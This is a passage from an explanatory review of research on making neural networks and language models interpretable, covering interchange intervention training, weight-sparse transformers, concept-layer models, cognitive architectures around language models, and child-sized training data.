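The best reply to the objection is that a faithful explanation also fails if nobody can use it. The applicant could not use a list of every weight in the bank's network. Miller argues that the experts who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge what lay users will find useful. A model of the reader can correct their guesses. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say they built CoXAM to improve people's actual understanding, not their satisfaction, and they measure understanding by whether people can predict or change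 the network's output. They also say designers should use such models to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses on real users.

Measuring performance is a better safeguard than asking for ratings, but it doesn't replace a test of the explanation itself. In the CoXAM study, the rules and weights agreed with the network on 90% of the cases that participants saw, but the simulations succeeded more often at reversing the output when they moved an attribute well past the point at which the explanation predicted a change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the two outputs was in a substantially different place in the explanations than in the network. A reader could therefore understand a rule, follow it exactly, and still fail because the rule was wrong about the network.

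Designers should therefore test whether an explanation is true of the system before they use a model of the reader to decide how to present it. The invented bank could tell the applicant that her repayments exceed 40% of her income, or that she would qualify if she repaid €100 less a month. Both statements are true of the network, so the bank can choose the one she is more likely to understand. It should not use the false explanation about her savings, however convincing she would find it. If a model of the reader predicted that the statement about repaying €100 less would lead some applicants to think that only their debts mattered, the bank could add that a higher income would help too.

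## Building language models that a cognitive model can describe

Researchers can try to build a network that has a procedure people can understand, instead of searching a finished network for one. They have trained networks to follow a chosen causal model, removed most of a network's connections, placed language models inside cognitive architectures, and limited a model's training text or memory to something closer to a person's.

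### Training a network to follow a chosen procedure

Researchers can use interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between two inputs, to train a network as well as to test it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* calls this method interchange intervention training. Researchers first write a causal model and decide which of the network's units should hold each variable. During training, they make swaps and adjust the weights to reduce any difference between the network's answer and the causal model's.

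The study illustrates this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. One unit should hold the first input and another the second, but each also picks up a little of the other input:

unit 1 = 0.45 · first + 0.05 · second

unit 2 = 0.05 · first + 0.50 · second

True counts as 1 and false as 0, and the network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs. When both are true, for example, the sum is 1.05. But suppose a researcher combines unit 1 from the input (true, false) with unit 2 from (false, true). Both units should now stand for "true", so the causal model outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps failed, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. After one training step based on a failed swap, all 32 passed.

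In a larger experiment, the researchers taught BERT the step it had only partly represented, the relation between matching phrases in two sentences. When they placed this step in the sixth layer or later, BERT got nearly every answer right and passed nearly every swap. They trained another copy of BERT on extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences. This copy also answered almost perfectly, but it failed most of the swaps, so the causal model described only the first copy.

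The method can also help a network handle unfamiliar inputs. In one task, a digit in the corner of a picture indicated which of three other digits to read. After ordinary training, a network was right 99% of the time on familiar combinations but never on new ones. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy on new combinations to 94%. The method helped much less when a network had to follow commands that required moving in a new direction. Accuracy there was 0.3%, or 15% with an additional training objective.

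Unlike in distributed alignment search, the researchers fix the mapping and train the network, so a flexible mapping cannot perform computations that the network itself should perform.

The method's main limitation is that someone has to know a suitable procedure in advance. The largest language model in the original study was BERT, which has 12 layers and learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. The causal model explains only how BERT uses the relation between the phrases, not how BERT works out that relation. Later studies have applied the method to the spelling of words in language models (2022) and glucose prediction for people with diabetes (2025), and *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to make a separate explainer mirror a classifier.

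### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code without choosing a procedure in advance. They used the ordinary next-token loss, but set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. To find the circuit for a task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the network accurate on that task. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary transformers with the same loss on the training material.

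One circuit uses 12 units and nine connections to close a string of text with a quotation mark that matches the opening one. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would cause the opposite mistake. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict errors from their explanation,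 which was not possible with the causal models of Alpaca's price comparisons.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a problem. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the leading models. They have instead begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with mappings between the activations of the two. In an early test, they changed the value for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used the mapping to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type of mark.

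A small circuit can still be an inaccurate description of the network. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly replicated the finding about circuit size, then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time.

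In another test, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could pass by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full network was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes this to the extraction method rather than to sparse training. Drori also set the removed units to zero instead of their average values, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful.

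In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, had a language model describe where the network's predictions changed, and checked the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse transformers, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse transformers still had no short, reliable description.

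### Less expensive constraints

Researchers can reduce this drawback by simplifying only part of a network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once. Each feed-forward part of their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat", and a circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability it gave that word. Reversing and amplifying a neuron for hunger made "eat" much less likely. The model needed feed-forward parts eight times as wide as those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. These researchers, too, found circuits by setting other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning applies to their results.

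Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added gates to the attention links between tokens in models that others had already trained. They then trained each model to close as many gates as possible without a large increase in next-token loss. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the links stayed open. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, which means the model typically gave the actual next token about 4% less probability. Across the two models they tested, circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections. OLMo-7B is much larger than the next-word predictors of Gao and colleagues, but only its attention became sparse, while its feed-forward parts stayed as dense as before.

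In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from their company, Guide Labs. Just before the final step, the model has a layer of labelled concepts, with a channel for information that the labels miss. The score of each possible token is a sum of contributions from this layer, so anyone with access to the model can calculate how much a concept contributed and strengthen or suppress it.

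Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. It is a diffusion model, but the company also added concept layers to smaller next-word predictors and found that this reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. If a concept such as "unreliable borrower" made the word "refuse" more likely, the company could measure that effect exactly but might still not know how the rest of the network had produced the concept.

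### Language models inside cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture can leave the language model unchanged and add readable structure around it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) sets out a general plan for this, called CoALA. An agent has a working memory for its current task and separate memories for past events, facts and ways of acting. It repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) explains. An action may affect the outside world or only the agent's memory. The cognitive architecture Soar uses rules to propose and select actions, whereas in CoALA a language model can do this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls CoALA a "design language" more than a new system, so there is no single loss of performance to measure.

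Other projects use language models to write rules for a cognitive architecture. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model turns ordinary language into rules for Soar, which runs them and returns the results so that the language model can improve the rules. *NL2CA* (2025) derives rules from descriptions of human experience and tests them in driving simulations. Once such rules run without the language model, they explain the agent's choices as completely as MYCIN's rules explained its diagnoses, even though the model that wrote them is opaque. But the agent then loses the language model's ability to handle situations that the rules do not cover. *NL2GenSym* says that the field still largely lacks solid experiments on combining language models with cognitive architectures.

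A language model can also stay in the system as an adviser. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot controlled by Soar that can check a language model's replies against its own knowledge of its surroundings, although its developers had done little to connect Soar and the language model. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) summarises another experiment, in which researchers trained a classifier to predict an ACT-R model's decisions from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, then fine-tuned the combined system on those decisions. Fine-tuning could make the system's decisions match ACT-R's, but only interventions could show whether Llama-2 had also learned ACT-R's steps.

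### An agent with a readable log

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave agents a puzzle from child psychology. A machine lights up when the right objects are on it, and the agent has to work out the rule by trying different objects. In some trials the rule changes partway through.

The agent's program has four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the instructions for the current stage and chooses an action. It can also move to another stage if the program allows that move. After at least ten steps, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges whether a rule that used to work has stopped working and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more can add a new stage for investigating the change.

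An invented log might read:

- Step 14: The red block and the blue cup no longer start the machine. Haiku's score is 7. The program adds the new stage.
- Step 15: Sonnet moves to the new stage.
- Step 16: Sonnet tests the red block alone.

The log shows why the new stage appeared and how an intervention would have changed the result. If an engineer had set the threshold at 8, the same score would not have added the stage. But the log does not show why Haiku gave a 7 or why Sonnet chose the red block. If either model wrote down a reason, it would need the same tests as any other explanation a language model gives of itself.

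It is also easy to misjudge which steps the readable program controls and which the opaque models control. The agent should move from the first stage to the second after testing every object, but Sonnet judges whether it has done so. The log could therefore show a permitted move even though Sonnet had skipped an object. If the program counted the tested objects instead, this step would be explainable. Unlike NEOMYCIN, which ran its strategic rules, Sonnet might not follow the instructions in its prompt.

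The added structure improved performance on trials where the rule changed, and the stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. The structure did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine responded unpredictably. The monitoring also required extra calls to a language model.

Such systems have two further problems. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) points out that an explanation based on a log can cover only what the log records. The names of an architecture's parts can also be misleading. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an agent system with 25 modules named after cognitive mechanisms, such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace". The values computed by 18 of the modules never reached the system's output, and none of the other seven influenced what the program did next. Even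 the number in a name could be wrong, as the "seven emotions" module had 12 emotions. These figures come from one system and may not be typical, but it is useful to test any architecture the same way, by tracing each module's result to the output and then checking whether changing that result has any effect.

### Child-sized data and human-like memory

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, with a separate category limited to 10 million. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people need between 10 million and 100 million words to learn language. K2-Horizon's first stage of training used roughly 100,000 times as much. Griffiths and colleagues report that language models trained on human-sized amounts of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities.

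They attribute the difference to inductive biases, a learner's tendencies to prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. For example, after seeing "1,2 → 3", one learner might continue "3,4 → 5" and another "3,4 → 3". If a network needs far more text than a child, it probably has different biases, and a cognitive model of how children learn language is unlikely to describe it. Training on less text makes this difference easier to study but does not remove it. Oh and Linzen recommend limiting a model's memory, which brings its predictions closer to those of human readers.

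Neither change makes the network's internal steps readable, but a small training text makes it easier to explain the model's behaviour by what it learned from. For example, researchers could test the explanation of GPT-4's counting errors by training a small model on text in which 29 was as common as 30. If such errors disappeared, the researchers would know that the frequency of the numbers had caused them. They would still need swaps or a sparse network to find out how the model counted.

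### Whether next-word training is the obstacle

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse transformers on the same next-token loss as ordinary ones, so this objective does not prevent a network from having circuits that people can understand. But it does not favour such circuits either, since the loss depends only on the predictions. Other objectives have the same problem. The copy of BERT trained on extra examples learned to classify pairs of sentences almost perfectly without following the causal model. The lack of constraints on a network's structure therefore explains the difficulty better than next-word prediction does.

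The timing of the constraints may also matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from image-recognition transformers after training did not make their circuits simpler. The researchers suggest that a network can organise its computation around sparse connections while it is learning, whereas removing weights later leaves the old organisation in place. They have not tested this by training the same networks from scratch. Draye and colleagues simplified attention in already trained language models by training them further, which suggests that constraints imposed later can sometimes work.

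A network's size is not clearly an obstacle. When Gao and colleagues made a sparse network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. Madsen and colleagues also found that their measures of interpretability improved with more computation.

The variety of behaviour is harder to deal with. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day examining each closely. At that rate, 10,000 circuits would take one person about 45 years. Automated methods could do much of this work, but Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

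Next-word training contributes to this problem indirectly, because it rewards a model for predicting anything that people write about. A bank that only needs to copy incomes and debts from letters could train a model for that task alone. If a sparse model of the size that researchers can now interpret were good enough, the bank might be able to afford 100 times the usual computation, which would be infeasible for a general chatbot.
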